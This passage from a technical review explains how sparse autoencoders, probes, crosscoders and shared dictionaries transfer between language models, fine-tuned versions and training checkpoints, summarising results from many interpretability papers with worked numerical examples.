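A linear map also requires choosing a layer in each model, and the wrong choice can make a shared feature look absent. The usual rule is to pair layers at the same relative depth, so that layer 8 of 16 goes with layer 16 of 32. Another is to count back from the output. Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the most similar layer in the larger one, as measured by SVCCA. For GPT-2, this paired layer 6 of 12 with layer 10 of 24, whereas relative depth would give layer 12. *KLAS* (2026) describes using measured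 similarity to choose where to stitch together Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. This gave slightly better answers on TruthfulQA than counting layers.

All these methods match each layer of one model to a single layer of the other. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) introduced MATCHA, which estimates the activations at each layer of B from a weighted mixture of all the layers of A. The weights can change from one input to the next. A matrix and a small non-linear network then translate the mixture into B's coordinates. They trained MATCHA on about a thousand conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs among seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

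To isolate the effect of layer pairing, they trained the same system with each layer paired to the one at the same relative depth. On held-out prompts, the activation in B closest to the translated one came from the right prompt 81 to 85 per cent of the time with learned mixtures and 69 to 76 per cent with fixed pairs. The gain was largest when translating from a smaller model to a larger one, and the researchers also report larger gains between model families than within them. Results were worse when each target layer could use only its most heavily weighted source layer.

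The learned weights mostly stayed near the same relative depth in both models but spread over several neighbouring layers. A feature that one model completes in a single layer may therefore develop over several in another, so a researcher who checks only one layer could miss part of it.

Better alignment helped less with an actual probe. Sudakov and colleagues took a probe that detects when one model is about to answer a trivia question wrongly, and applied it to other models' translated activations. Its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.69 with MATCHA and 0.65 to 0.66 with fixed relative depth. With a linear map, a researcher can transpose the matrix to get a fixed probe direction and store it for the new model. This isn't possible with MATCHA, because its layer weights depend on the input and its last step is non-linear. The researcher has to translate the new model's activations each time before applying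 the old probe, although this takes only about 0.06 milliseconds.

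## Transfer to a further-trained version of the same model

A developer can make a new model by training from random weights or by continuing to train the weights of an old model. Chat models are usually continuations of a base model, which the developer trains to predict text and then fine-tunes on conversations. Later checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers save during training) are continuations too. A researcher studying a continuation can first try the old SAE or probe unchanged, whereas reusing features in a model trained from scratch requires something like the linear maps of the previous section.

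### Why the old coordinates usually survive

Two models trained from scratch have different residual stream coordinates because they start from different random weights. A further-trained version of a model starts with the original's coordinates. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match wouldn't improve its predictions, so training doesn't push the weights toward such a rotation.

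Further training can still change individual features. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses a toy model that learns two tasks in turn. If the second task never involves a feature from the first, learning it doesn't update that feature's direction, although weight decay (a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step) can still make the feature fade. A feature's direction is most likely to change when both tasks use the same features in conflicting ways. In a real network, features share weights, so learning the second task may alter even features it doesn't use.

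A small change in a model's activations can cause a larger change in the SAE's latent activations. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation $(3.1, 3.9)$ activated only the chess latent. Turning it by 15 degrees gives about $(1.98, 4.57)$. The chess latent is still active, at 4.85, but the second latent is now active too, because its value of 4.57 exceeds the threshold of 4.5. The cosine between the old and new activations is 0.97, while the cosine between the two lists of latent activations, $(0, 0, 4.98)$ and $(0, 4.57, 4.85)$, is 0.73.

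Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found this pattern in Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. Chopra fine-tuned copies of the model on four different tasks and ran published SAEs on them without changing the SAEs. After 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original model's, but the SAE latent activations had a similarity of 0.56. At layer 7, the latent similarity was higher, at 0.87. Chopra takes the gap between activation and latent similarity as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the activation space. Thresholds could also account for some of the gap, as in the example.

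### The first tests on chat models

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the base version of Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, each with about 131,000 latents, then tested each on both models. The last column shows how much the model's next-token loss rose when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstructions.

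| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Judging by the loss, the SAE trained on the base model did almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE, though it needed more active latents. The chat model's SAE transferred less well to the base model.

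These results are for web text and exclude the tokens with extremely large activations, which are about 0.2 per cent of the total and mostly line breaks and the marker that opens a text. Including those tokens lowered the base SAE's explained variance on the chat model from 0.61 to 0.32. The researchers then trained the base SAE on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens, which raised the explained variance to 0.65. Training the chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens.

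Transfer failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B. Its base and chat weights differed unusually much, which Kissane and colleagues consider the explanation.

A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024), tested transfer to more specialised models. The base SAE's explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58 on a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, and from 0.97 to −10.27 on a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned for Python. A score of −10.27 means the squared error was over eleven times what it would be from always guessing the average activation. The Python model was built from Gemma's instruction-tuned version, so it had also been through the instruction tuning that had already caused transfer to fail.

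Comparing the base and fine-tuned models' activations would have predicted both results without running the SAE. Their average cosine similarity was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. Even in Gemma, the activations of about 10 per cent of a sample of latents correlated above 0.8 between the two models, though the researchers warn that this could be noise. Both tests used the text the SAEs had been trained on, not the mathematics and code that people would use the new models for.

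### What later tests changed

Results from newer models suggest that the Gemma failure was an exception. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at three depths in six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They measured the effect of new text separately from that of new weights. Switching from web text to conversations, while keeping the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent. Switching to the chat model added only a further 2 to 3 per cent, so most of the loss came from the unfamiliar text. Qwen's SAEs lost very little, possibly because its base models had already been trained on many conversations.

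The method also works for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by repeatedly filling in masked tokens. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well in the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

Results after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, are more mixed. *SAEPO* (2026) reports on a small Qwen3 model trained this way on mathematics and code. The cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions by the base SAE fell only from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940 for mathematics, and less for code. Between 94 and 97 per cent of the 1,000 most frequently active latents were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This test is loose because a latent can stay frequently active while responding to different tokens.

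A probe fitted to one version of a model can become outdated as training continues. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fitted to a base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on code. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint gave 0.792 at the end, so about half of the decline came from using an outdated probe. However, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harmfulness probes from four base models still worked on their chat versions and on versions trained on another model's reasoning, even though the representations had measurably rotated.

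Small losses can add up over many updates. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each time on text that the previous round's model had written. They gave other copies the same amount of training on human text. The original SAEs fitted the models trained on model-written text progressively worse than those trained on human text. In Gemma, an early layer hardly changed while a late one changed a lot, as in Chopra's experiment.

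Adapting the old SAE to each new model removed most of this gap in reconstruction, but in Pythia it didn't restore the usefulness of individual latents. Gupte and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise concepts from all of an SAE's latents or from only the best one, two or five. Classifiers using all the latents did about as well as in the comparison models, but those using only a few did worse. The information was still present but was spread over more latents, much as two SAEs can span the same plane with different directions. In Gemma, adaptation mostly restored the classifiers' performance too, and the researchers trained only one sequence of models per condition. Still, an SAE adapted with little compute may need new labels even if it reconstructs well.

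### Following one feature with a crosscoder

An old SAE can reveal that a model has changed without revealing which features moved. Training a new SAE for each checkpoint brings back the problem of matching latents. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, define it as

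$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{enc}\,a^\theta(x) + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{dec}\,f(x) + b^\theta_{dec},$$

where $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation of checkpoint $\theta$ on token $x$. The encoder adds up contributions from all the checkpoints to produce a single list of latent activations, $f(x)$. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder. A chess latent therefore has one activation per token but a separate direction for every checkpoint, and comparing those directions shows how the feature moved.

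Training minimises

$$\sum_\theta \lVert a^\theta(x) - \hat a^\theta(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\theta\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert W^\theta_{dec,i}\rVert\big),$$

where $W^\theta_{dec,i}$ is latent $i$'s direction at checkpoint $\theta$ and $\Omega$ penalises active latents. If a checkpoint doesn't yet represent chess, a long chess direction there would worsen the reconstruction and increase the penalty, so training shrinks it. The length of the direction, called the decoder norm, is thus a sign of whether the feature is present. Norms of 0.02, 0.5 and 1 at three checkpoints would suggest that chess was absent, then weak, then fully formed.

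A near-zero norm in the base model isn't always a reliable sign that a feature is new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that the sparsity penalty causes in comparisons of base and chat models. The penalty can shrink a feature's direction in the base model to almost nothing even though that model weakly represents the feature. For this reason, Ge and colleagues checked their norms against probes.

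Sharing one list of activations across all checkpoints is also a limitation, because a latent can't respond to one set of inputs early in training and a different set later. If the inputs that activate a feature changed during training, the feature would probably show up as one latent disappearing and another appearing.

### When features appear, rotate and vanish

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, from random weights to the last step, 143,000. Some latents, mostly for specific tokens, were present from the start. Their norms dropped sharply around step 128, recovered and then slowly declined. Most other latents began to form around step 1,000.

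Directions also changed most around step 1,000. A feature's directions before and after that point were nearly perpendicular, but afterwards they rotated only gradually, and the final direction still resembled the one just after step 1,000. A probe from step 500 would therefore probably be useless at the end of training, while one from step 5,000 might still work. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) gives some support for this in another model, Apertus-8B, where a probe trained at step 400,000 to predict the model's performance still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000.

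Most features that appeared during training were present at more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a feature that first appears at step 1,000, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before that step, leaving 21, or 66 per cent. Most features therefore lasted almost to the end of training.

More complex features tended to appear later, though the correlation was modest (0.31 in a sample of 100). Latents that respond to the previous token mostly formed between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those for induction and for wider context mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

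A feature can be present without mattering much to the model's answers. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured each latent's effect on grammar as well as its norm. They used sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The teachers near the desk are". A latent's indirect effect, $\mathrm{IE}$, is how far removing it would shift the model's preference from the correct verb to the wrong one, which they estimated from gradients. Its relative effect at checkpoint $c$ is

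$$\frac{|\mathrm{IE}^c_i|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}^{c'}_i|}.$$

For example, effects of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12 at three checkpoints give relative effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The formula ignores signs, so a latent that went from helping the model to harming it by the same amount would seem unchanged.

They trained crosscoders on checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, all with about a billion parameters. Pythia's accuracy on these sentences rose from near chance to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. This range includes Ge and colleagues' turning point at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens.

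Pythia's accuracy then levelled off, but its features kept changing. These are relative effects for three latents:

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

In Pythia, more general grammatical detectors replaced detectors for particular tokens as training continued, so steady accuracy did not mean that an old list of features was still complete. OLMo showed a similar trend up to 3 trillion tokens. In the multilingual model BLOOM, several early latents worked in only one language. By the end of training, more latents worked in several languages, although Hindi and Arabic still shared fewer with the others.

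### Fine-tuning and merging

In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2025) found much less persistence after fine-tuning. They trained a one-layer model on English and Python, then fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and another on simple stories. They merged the two fine-tuned copies by interpolating between their weights. They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 latents for each model and counted a feature as persisting if a latent in the later model's SAE correlated with it above 0.8.

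Only 959 base latents, about 6 per cent, persisted into either fine-tuned model. The merged model had 1,210 latents traceable to its two parent models, of which 481 came from the base model and 729 first appeared during fine-tuning. A latent for variable assignment persisted throughout, with an average correlation of 0.85. A latent for handling errors in Python did not persist after fine-tuning on Lua, where its best match had a correlation of 0.41.

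The 6 per cent probably exaggerates how much the models forgot. Horn and Elliott trained the SAEs separately, and on different mixtures of text, so some latents would have failed to match even if the model hadn't changed. They didn't report how many latents two SAEs of the same model would share. Running the base SAE on the fine-tuned models, as Kissane and colleagues did, would have removed this source of mismatches. The loss of the Python latent is easier to believe, because it is of little use in a model trained only on Lua.

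### Same direction, different trigger or effect

Earlier layers determine when a feature's direction becomes active, and later layers determine what effect it has. Further training can change either without changing the direction itself. An old SAE could therefore reconstruct the new model's activations well even if some of its feature labels were no longer correct.

Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training often makes existing features active in new contexts. They examined the roughly 13 to 17 per cent of tokens where the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, only 10 to 50 per cent of the latents active in either model were active in both, yet the SAE captured much of the change in activations. Low overlap alone is weak evidence for their claim, since rotating an activation by even 15 degrees can push another latent over its threshold.

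Galichin and colleagues' experiment on refusals is stronger. Earlier researchers had found a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B's base SAE that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, first using the chat model's activations and then the base model's. The two searches shared only 5 of their top 64 latents. They then combined each set of 64 to approximate the refusal direction. Removing the approximation based on the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent, while removing the one based on the base model's lowered it only to about 70 per cent.

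The directions that mediate refusal were thus already in the base dictionary, but most weren't among the directions that responded most to harmful requests until after chat training. The prompts differed slightly because only the chat model used a chat template, which may account for some of this change. Either way, labels based on the base model's activations would have given little indication that these latents would become important for safety.

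Further training can also change a feature's effect. In Masip and colleagues' toy model, the later computation reads a feature with direction $\phi$ using a vector $w$, so the feature's effect is proportional to $w^\top\phi$. If $\phi = (1, 0)$ and further training changes $w$ from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, then $w^\top\phi$ falls from 2 to 0 and the feature no longer has an effect, though its direction has not changed.

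*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar result in language models, using probes for information about who wrote a text. The probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss at the positions of the text itself, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, even a newly fitted probe did worse at that position after post-training, on at least one set of texts. Testing an old probe only on the text positions would have missed this change.

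### Changes too small for a standard crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact, can greatly change its behaviour while barely changing its activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) explains why a standard crosscoder tends to miss the change. The crosscoder can use only a limited number of latents at once, so if a common feature would reduce the squared error by 1 and the new behaviour's feature would reduce it by 0.01, training favours the common one.

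Their version reserves 80 per cent of the dictionary for differences between the two models. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the same token, and $z_\Delta$ the activations of the reserved latents. They add the loss

$$\lVert (b-a) - (W_{ft} - W_{base})\,z_\Delta\rVert^2,$$

where $W_{ft}$ and $W_{base}$ contain the reserved latents' directions in each model. The other latents can't reduce this loss, however useful they are for reconstruction. The training text includes answers written by both models, and both models process every answer, which makes their differences appear more often.

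Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models with implanted behaviours, including false beliefs about baking, harmful financial advice and a preference for cats learned from sequences of numbers. They counted a method as successful on a model if it recovered a latent that responded to relevant text and steering with that latent changed the behaviour. Their method succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for an earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents and four for a standard sparse crosscoder. Steering only weakly affected the preference for cats unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

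A method designed to find differences might invent them, so they also ran it on two identical copies of a Llama model. They compared the decoder norms using

$$\frac{\lVert d^{base}_i\rVert}{\lVert d^{base}_i\rVert + \lVert d^{ft}_i\rVert},$$

which is 0.5 when latent $i$'s direction has the same length in both models. All the reserved latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a consistent effect when used for steering.

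Several of the recovered directions also worked in the base model. The base model normally said no when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F for cakes, but it accepted this false claim when the researchers added the baking direction. Its later layers could therefore already respond to that direction.

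## One labelled dictionary for many models

A linear map carries features from one model to only one other. The "periodic table" that Olah and colleagues hoped for would need a single labelled dictionary to which each new model could be attached. Researchers can map other models onto an existing labelled SAE, or they can train a dictionary on several models together, freeze it and attach later models to it.

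### From a label to a direction in another model

Puri and colleagues started from an existing SAE with automatically written labels. It came from Gemma Scope and had 16,384 latents, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They called this labelled SAE a Concept Atlas.

To look for chess in a Llama or Qwen model, a researcher first writes a query, which is a list of 16,384 numbers with a 1 for every latent whose label is about chess and a 0 for the rest. If no label fits, the researcher can run texts about the topic through Gemma and use the average latent activations as the query.

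To translate queries, Puri and colleagues ran both models on 500,000 sentences from the Pile. For each sentence, they kept only the highest value that each atlas latent, and each dimension of the other model's layer, reached on any token. With one value per sentence, it doesn't matter that the models split text into different tokens. They then fitted a matrix $T$ with a row for each dimension of the new model's layer and a column for each atlas latent. Of the five fitting methods they tried, Procrustes worked best. It makes the rows of $T$ perpendicular to one another and gives them length 1. The direction for a query $q$ is

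$$s = T\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}.$$

Suppose the atlas has three latents, for chess, dogs and London, the new model's layer has two dimensions, and the fit gives

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The chess query $(1, 0, 0)$ becomes the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the dog query becomes $(0.8, -0.6)$. A query for both, $(1, 1, 0)$, becomes about $(0.99, 0.14)$. The London query becomes $(0, 0)$, which gives the researcher no direction. The real layers also have fewer dimensions than the atlas has latents, so the translated directions can't all be independent, and some labels may translate poorly.

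The researcher can use $s$ to rank texts by how strongly they involve the concept, or add a multiple of it to the new model's activations to steer the model. The same direction works for both because probes and steering directions transfer by the same rule under Procrustes. The largest entries of $s$ also indicate which of the new model's neurons respond to the concept. In an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the chess query led to a neuron that responds to annotated games, with phrases such as "White goes for a tactical blow".

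Other matches were looser. Puri and colleagues translated a query for dreams and vivid experiences into three versions of Llama and looked at a neuron in each. The neurons' example texts were about dreams that feel real, a hallucination caused by tiredness, and waking up on a plane. All three are related to the query, but copying the atlas label to all three neurons would probably mislabel at least one.

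### How well the translated queries work

Puri and colleagues tested the translation on 100 randomly chosen atlas latents. For each one, they ranked 500,000 held-out sentences by similarity to the translated direction in the new model, and checked whether the sentences that activate the latent in Gemma came first. They scored each ranking by its average precision. At each correct sentence, they calculated the share of sentences up to that point that were correct, then averaged those shares. If the correct sentences are in positions 1, 3 and 6, the shares are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the average precision is 0.72.

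Across GPT-2 and models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, average precision was between 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.046 for a random ranking. The translated directions evidently carry much of the right information, but using one to monitor a model would produce many false alarms. Some of the shortfall may reflect real differences between the models rather than errors in the map, since a Llama model need not group texts exactly as Gemma does.

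A second test gave a much higher score, 0.97. Puri and colleagues took neurons that already had descriptions from layer 19 of Llama's instruction-tuned version, and had a language model write 20 texts to fit each description. They ran these texts through Gemma, turned the average latent activations into a query, translated it into Llama and checked how highly the original neuron ranked. The score is the average of 1 divided by the neuron's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5.

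This test used only 454 of the layer's roughly 14,000 neurons. Puri and colleagues had dropped neurons with unreliable descriptions and neurons that the generated texts didn't activate properly. Their random score of 0.015 is about what would be expected from ranking 454 candidates, so each search apparently covered only those 454. The result shows that translation can distinguish well-described neurons from one another, but it provides little evidence about the many neurons that nobody can describe well.

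For steering, they built queries for ten topics, such as gardening and video games, by combining between 4 and 34 atlas latents each. They let the steered model continue 32 short prompts, and had another language model judge whether the topic appeared. If $r_0$ is the share of continuations on the topic without steering and $r$ is the share with it, their score is

$$100 \times \frac{r - r_0}{1 - r_0}.$$

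For example, an increase from 10 to 55 per cent scores 50. GPT-2 scored 24 and Qwen 2.5 3B scored 25. Llama scored between 27 and 55 when steered at a single layer, and 85 when steered at five layers at once, compared with 2 for random directions. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Puri and colleagues used the best steering strength for each topic and didn't penalise incoherent text. When they steered Llama towards Reddit comments, it answered a request for a joke by repeating that it wasn't sure it understood the joke.

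The 5.6-point gap mentioned earlier between translated steering vectors and Llama's own was measured with vectors built from example texts, so it doesn't measure how well someone could steer with the atlas labels alone.

The translation needs only unlabelled text, and much less of it than Puri and colleagues used. These are the results for layer 19 of Llama:

| Sentences used to fit the map | Average precision | Neuron retrieval score |
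|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 500,000 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

At about 30 tokens per sentence, 50,000 sentences come to 1.5 million tokens, whereas training an SAE usually takes hundreds of millions or billions.

### Training a dictionary on several models

An atlas from one model contains only the part of that model's representations that one SAE found. A dictionary trained on several models should depend less on the peculiarities of any one. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) built such a dictionary for the image models DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). At each training step, they picked one model at random and encoded its activations as a sparse list of latent values. A separate decoder for each model then reconstructed that model's activations for the same images from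 this list. This training method favours latents that are useful for every model.

More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents were active about equally often in all three models, and latents that were active in all three at once tended to contribute more to the reconstruction. A few were active only in DinoV2, including some for lines converging towards a vanishing point. Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE for each model and found that only 23 to 38 per cent of the shared dictionary's directions had a close match (cosine above 0.5) in those SAEs. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. The low overlap is weak evidence for this, however, because Paulo and Belrose found that even two SAEs of a single model can share only a minority of their latents.

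*SharedSAE* extends the idea to language models and adds a way to attach new ones. It uses four base models with one to two billion parameters, each from a different developer and with a different tokeniser: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active per token, and was trained on data from 3.9 million positions in English educational web pages.

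The four models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to find positions where all four had processed exactly the same text. If one model has "1989" as a single token and another has "198" followed by "9", the matching program compares "1989" with "198" and adds the second model's next token because "198" is shorter. The two strings now match, so the program keeps the first model's activation at "1989" and the second model's at "9". Single tokens matched at once in 93 per cent of cases. The program failed on nine of about 11,500 stretches of text, mostly because some tokenisers break scripts such as Khmer into fragments of characters.

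Each model $m$ has its own encoder and decoder. Its encoder turns the activation $x_m$ into a list with one number per shared latent,

$$a_m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^m_{enc}(x_m - b_m) + b^m_{lat}\big),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training then has to choose the 128 latents to keep. Adding up the four lists and keeping the largest entries would let one model dominate, because Gemma's activations are up to a thousand times larger than the others'. In a trial without any correction, Gemma contributed 93 per cent of the total. The researchers therefore divided each list by its length before adding:

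$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\Big).$$

Here $I$ is the set of latents that stay active. Suppose there are two models, three latents and room for only one active latent. If the lists are $(30, 40, 0)$ and $(4, 0, 3)$, their plain sum is $(34, 40, 3)$, which selects the second latent only because the first model's numbers are larger. Dividing each list by its length, 50 and 5, gives $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. Their sum is $(1.4, 0.8, 0.6)$, which selects the first latent. The division affects only the selection, and the selected latents keep their original activations.

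To use a crosscoder, a researcher has to run every model. In this design, each model has its own list, so a researcher should be able to study one model without running the others. But one model's list alone can select different latents than all the lists together. In the example, the first model's list alone would select the second latent. A decoder trained only on joint selections would not have been trained to handle this.

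For this reason, the researchers based the selection on a single randomly chosen model in half of the training steps. When Gemma ran alone, the dictionary explained 73 per cent of the variance in its activations, compared with 16 per cent in an early version without this practice.

The training loss has two main parts,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m, \hat x_m) \;+\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat x_{m\to m'}),$$

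where $N$ is the number of models and $E$ is the squared error relative to the size of the activation. In the first part, each model's latents rebuild its own activation. In the second, they rebuild every other model's activation after an adjustment for scale. The second part forces latent 500, say, to respond to the same inputs in every model.

### The cost of sharing and what the models share

The shared dictionary reconstructs each model nearly as well as a dictionary made for that model alone. These are the explained variances on held-out text, with each model running on its own:

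| Model | Its own SAE | Shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.838 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.807 | 0.794 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.812 | 0.795 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.868 | 0.821 |
| Average | 0.831 | 0.803 |

On average, the shared dictionary retains 96.6 per cent of what the separate SAEs explain. The researchers also inserted the reconstructions into the models and measured the effect on next-token predictions. Replacing an activation with the average activation makes predictions much worse. The shared dictionary's reconstructions avoided 95.7 per cent of that damage, compared with 96.3 per cent for those from the separate SAEs.

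The latents' activations also correlate across models much more strongly than those of separate SAEs. When each model ran alone, the median correlation between a latent's activations in two models was 0.79. For separate SAEs, with each latent paired with its best match in another model, the median was 0.43. Even two SAEs of the same model, Qwen3, trained with different seeds, reached only 0.77.

The training loss rewards this agreement, and removing the second part of the loss lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 in an early version of the system, while barely affecting how well each model's latents rebuilt its own activations. But the loss can't create the agreement on its own, because each encoder takes input only from its own model. If a latent has correlated activations in two models on new text, both models must contain a direction that tracks the same inputs. The correlation was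 also fairly high, at 0.72, on Wikipedia, which the dictionary wasn't trained on.

When SAEs are trained separately, chance determines some of the results, such as which of two sets of directions describes a plane. Joint training probably settles these choices, because the second part of the loss favours a description that works for all four models. If so, a shared dictionary reduces the problem of unstable latents without being any more canonical.

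The agreement is weaker for individual tokens. When each model ran alone, about 59 of the 128 latents selected per token were the same in all four. Those 59 explain 0.73 of the variance, compared with 0.80 for all 128, so the models mostly differ in the less important latents.

### Attaching a new model

After training the dictionary, the researchers froze the labels and the original models' encoders and decoders. To attach a new model, they ran it on the same text and trained an encoder and a decoder for it. The active latents came from the original models' joint selection in half of the training steps and from the new model's own list in the other half.

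The new encoder and decoder together have as many parameters as a separate SAE of the same width, so attaching a model still requires SAE training. The advantage is that each latent should keep its existing meaning in the new model, so nobody has to match or label it again.

| New model | Relation to the training models | Share of its own SAE's explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four in turn | Left out of training | 97.9% on average |
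| Qwen3.5 2B | Newer generation of Qwen3 | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | From another developer, Tencent | 101.0% |

Qwen3.5 is the closest example here to a real case of one model succeeding another. It comes from the same developer as Qwen3 but has a substantially different design. Three out of every four layers use linear attention, which moves information between tokens with less computation. The result again depended on training in selecting latents alone. Without that training, the attached Qwen3.5 reached only 43 per cent of the variance explained by its own SAE.

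Hunyuan tests the dictionary on a model from a developer, Tencent, whose models were not used in training. According to *SharedSAE*, Tencent released Hunyuan after the dictionary was trained. That order is doubtful, because the paper dates Hunyuan to 2025 but lists software from April 2026 among its training tools. Even if the order is wrong, the dictionary was not trained on Hunyuan's activations, which matters more for this test than the release date.

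The attached models also used the latents in much the same way as the original ones. The researchers checked six latents in detail. The activations of these latents in the attached models correlated with those in the original models at between 0.64 and 0.99, with a latent for conditional uses of "would" near the top of this range and one for programming operations near the bottom.

They compared their method with two simpler ones. For the first, they fitted a linear map from the new model to Qwen3, used Qwen3's encoder and decoder, and mapped the result back. This is close to what Puri and colleagues did, although here a ridge map worked better than Procrustes. For the second, based on a proposal for a reference atlas of features, they trained only a decoder for the new model and took the latent activations from the original models. The table gives explained variance as a share of what the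 model's own SAE achieves:

| Method | Gemma 3, left out of training | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| New decoder only | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Linear map to Qwen3 | 69.2% | 67.0% |

The linear map keeps about as much as the SAEs that Chen and colleagues transferred between models without further training (58 to 73 per cent). But it did much better at identifying latents. In Qwen3.5, the median correlation with the original models was 0.76 for the linear map and 0.78 for the new encoder and decoder. A simple map may therefore be enough to find known features in a new model. It is a poor basis for describing everything in the model's activations, because it misses about a third of what an SAE could explain.

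One can freeze a common coordinate system instead of a list of latents. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, trained a shared space with 3,072 dimensions on four models from different families. Each model has its own pair of linear adapters, which translate its activations into the shared space and back. Between the adapters are two small networks that all the models use. To add a new model, they trained only its adapters, so that its activations in the shared space landed close to the average of the original models' activations there for the same text.

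Any tool built in the shared space then works on every attached model. Kim and colleagues trained one SAE in that space, with 32 active latents per token, before attaching OLMo 2 7B. On the same text, OLMo shared about 24 of its 32 active latents with each original model, as many as the original models shared with one another. Nine probes trained on the original models, for properties such as toxicity and sentiment, had an average AUROC of 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the models they were trained on. Ten more models, with between 1.2 and 14.8 billion parameters, also attached successfully. For OLMo, 10,000 matched text positions were enough to attach it accurately.

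This success applies only to models that passed a screening test. Before building the shared space, Kim and colleagues fitted a ridge map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and checked how often it picked out the right text from 4,096. The models they kept scored at least 90 per cent, and those they rejected scored 5 per cent or less. They don't explain why some models fail, and a researcher can't assume that the next important model will pass.

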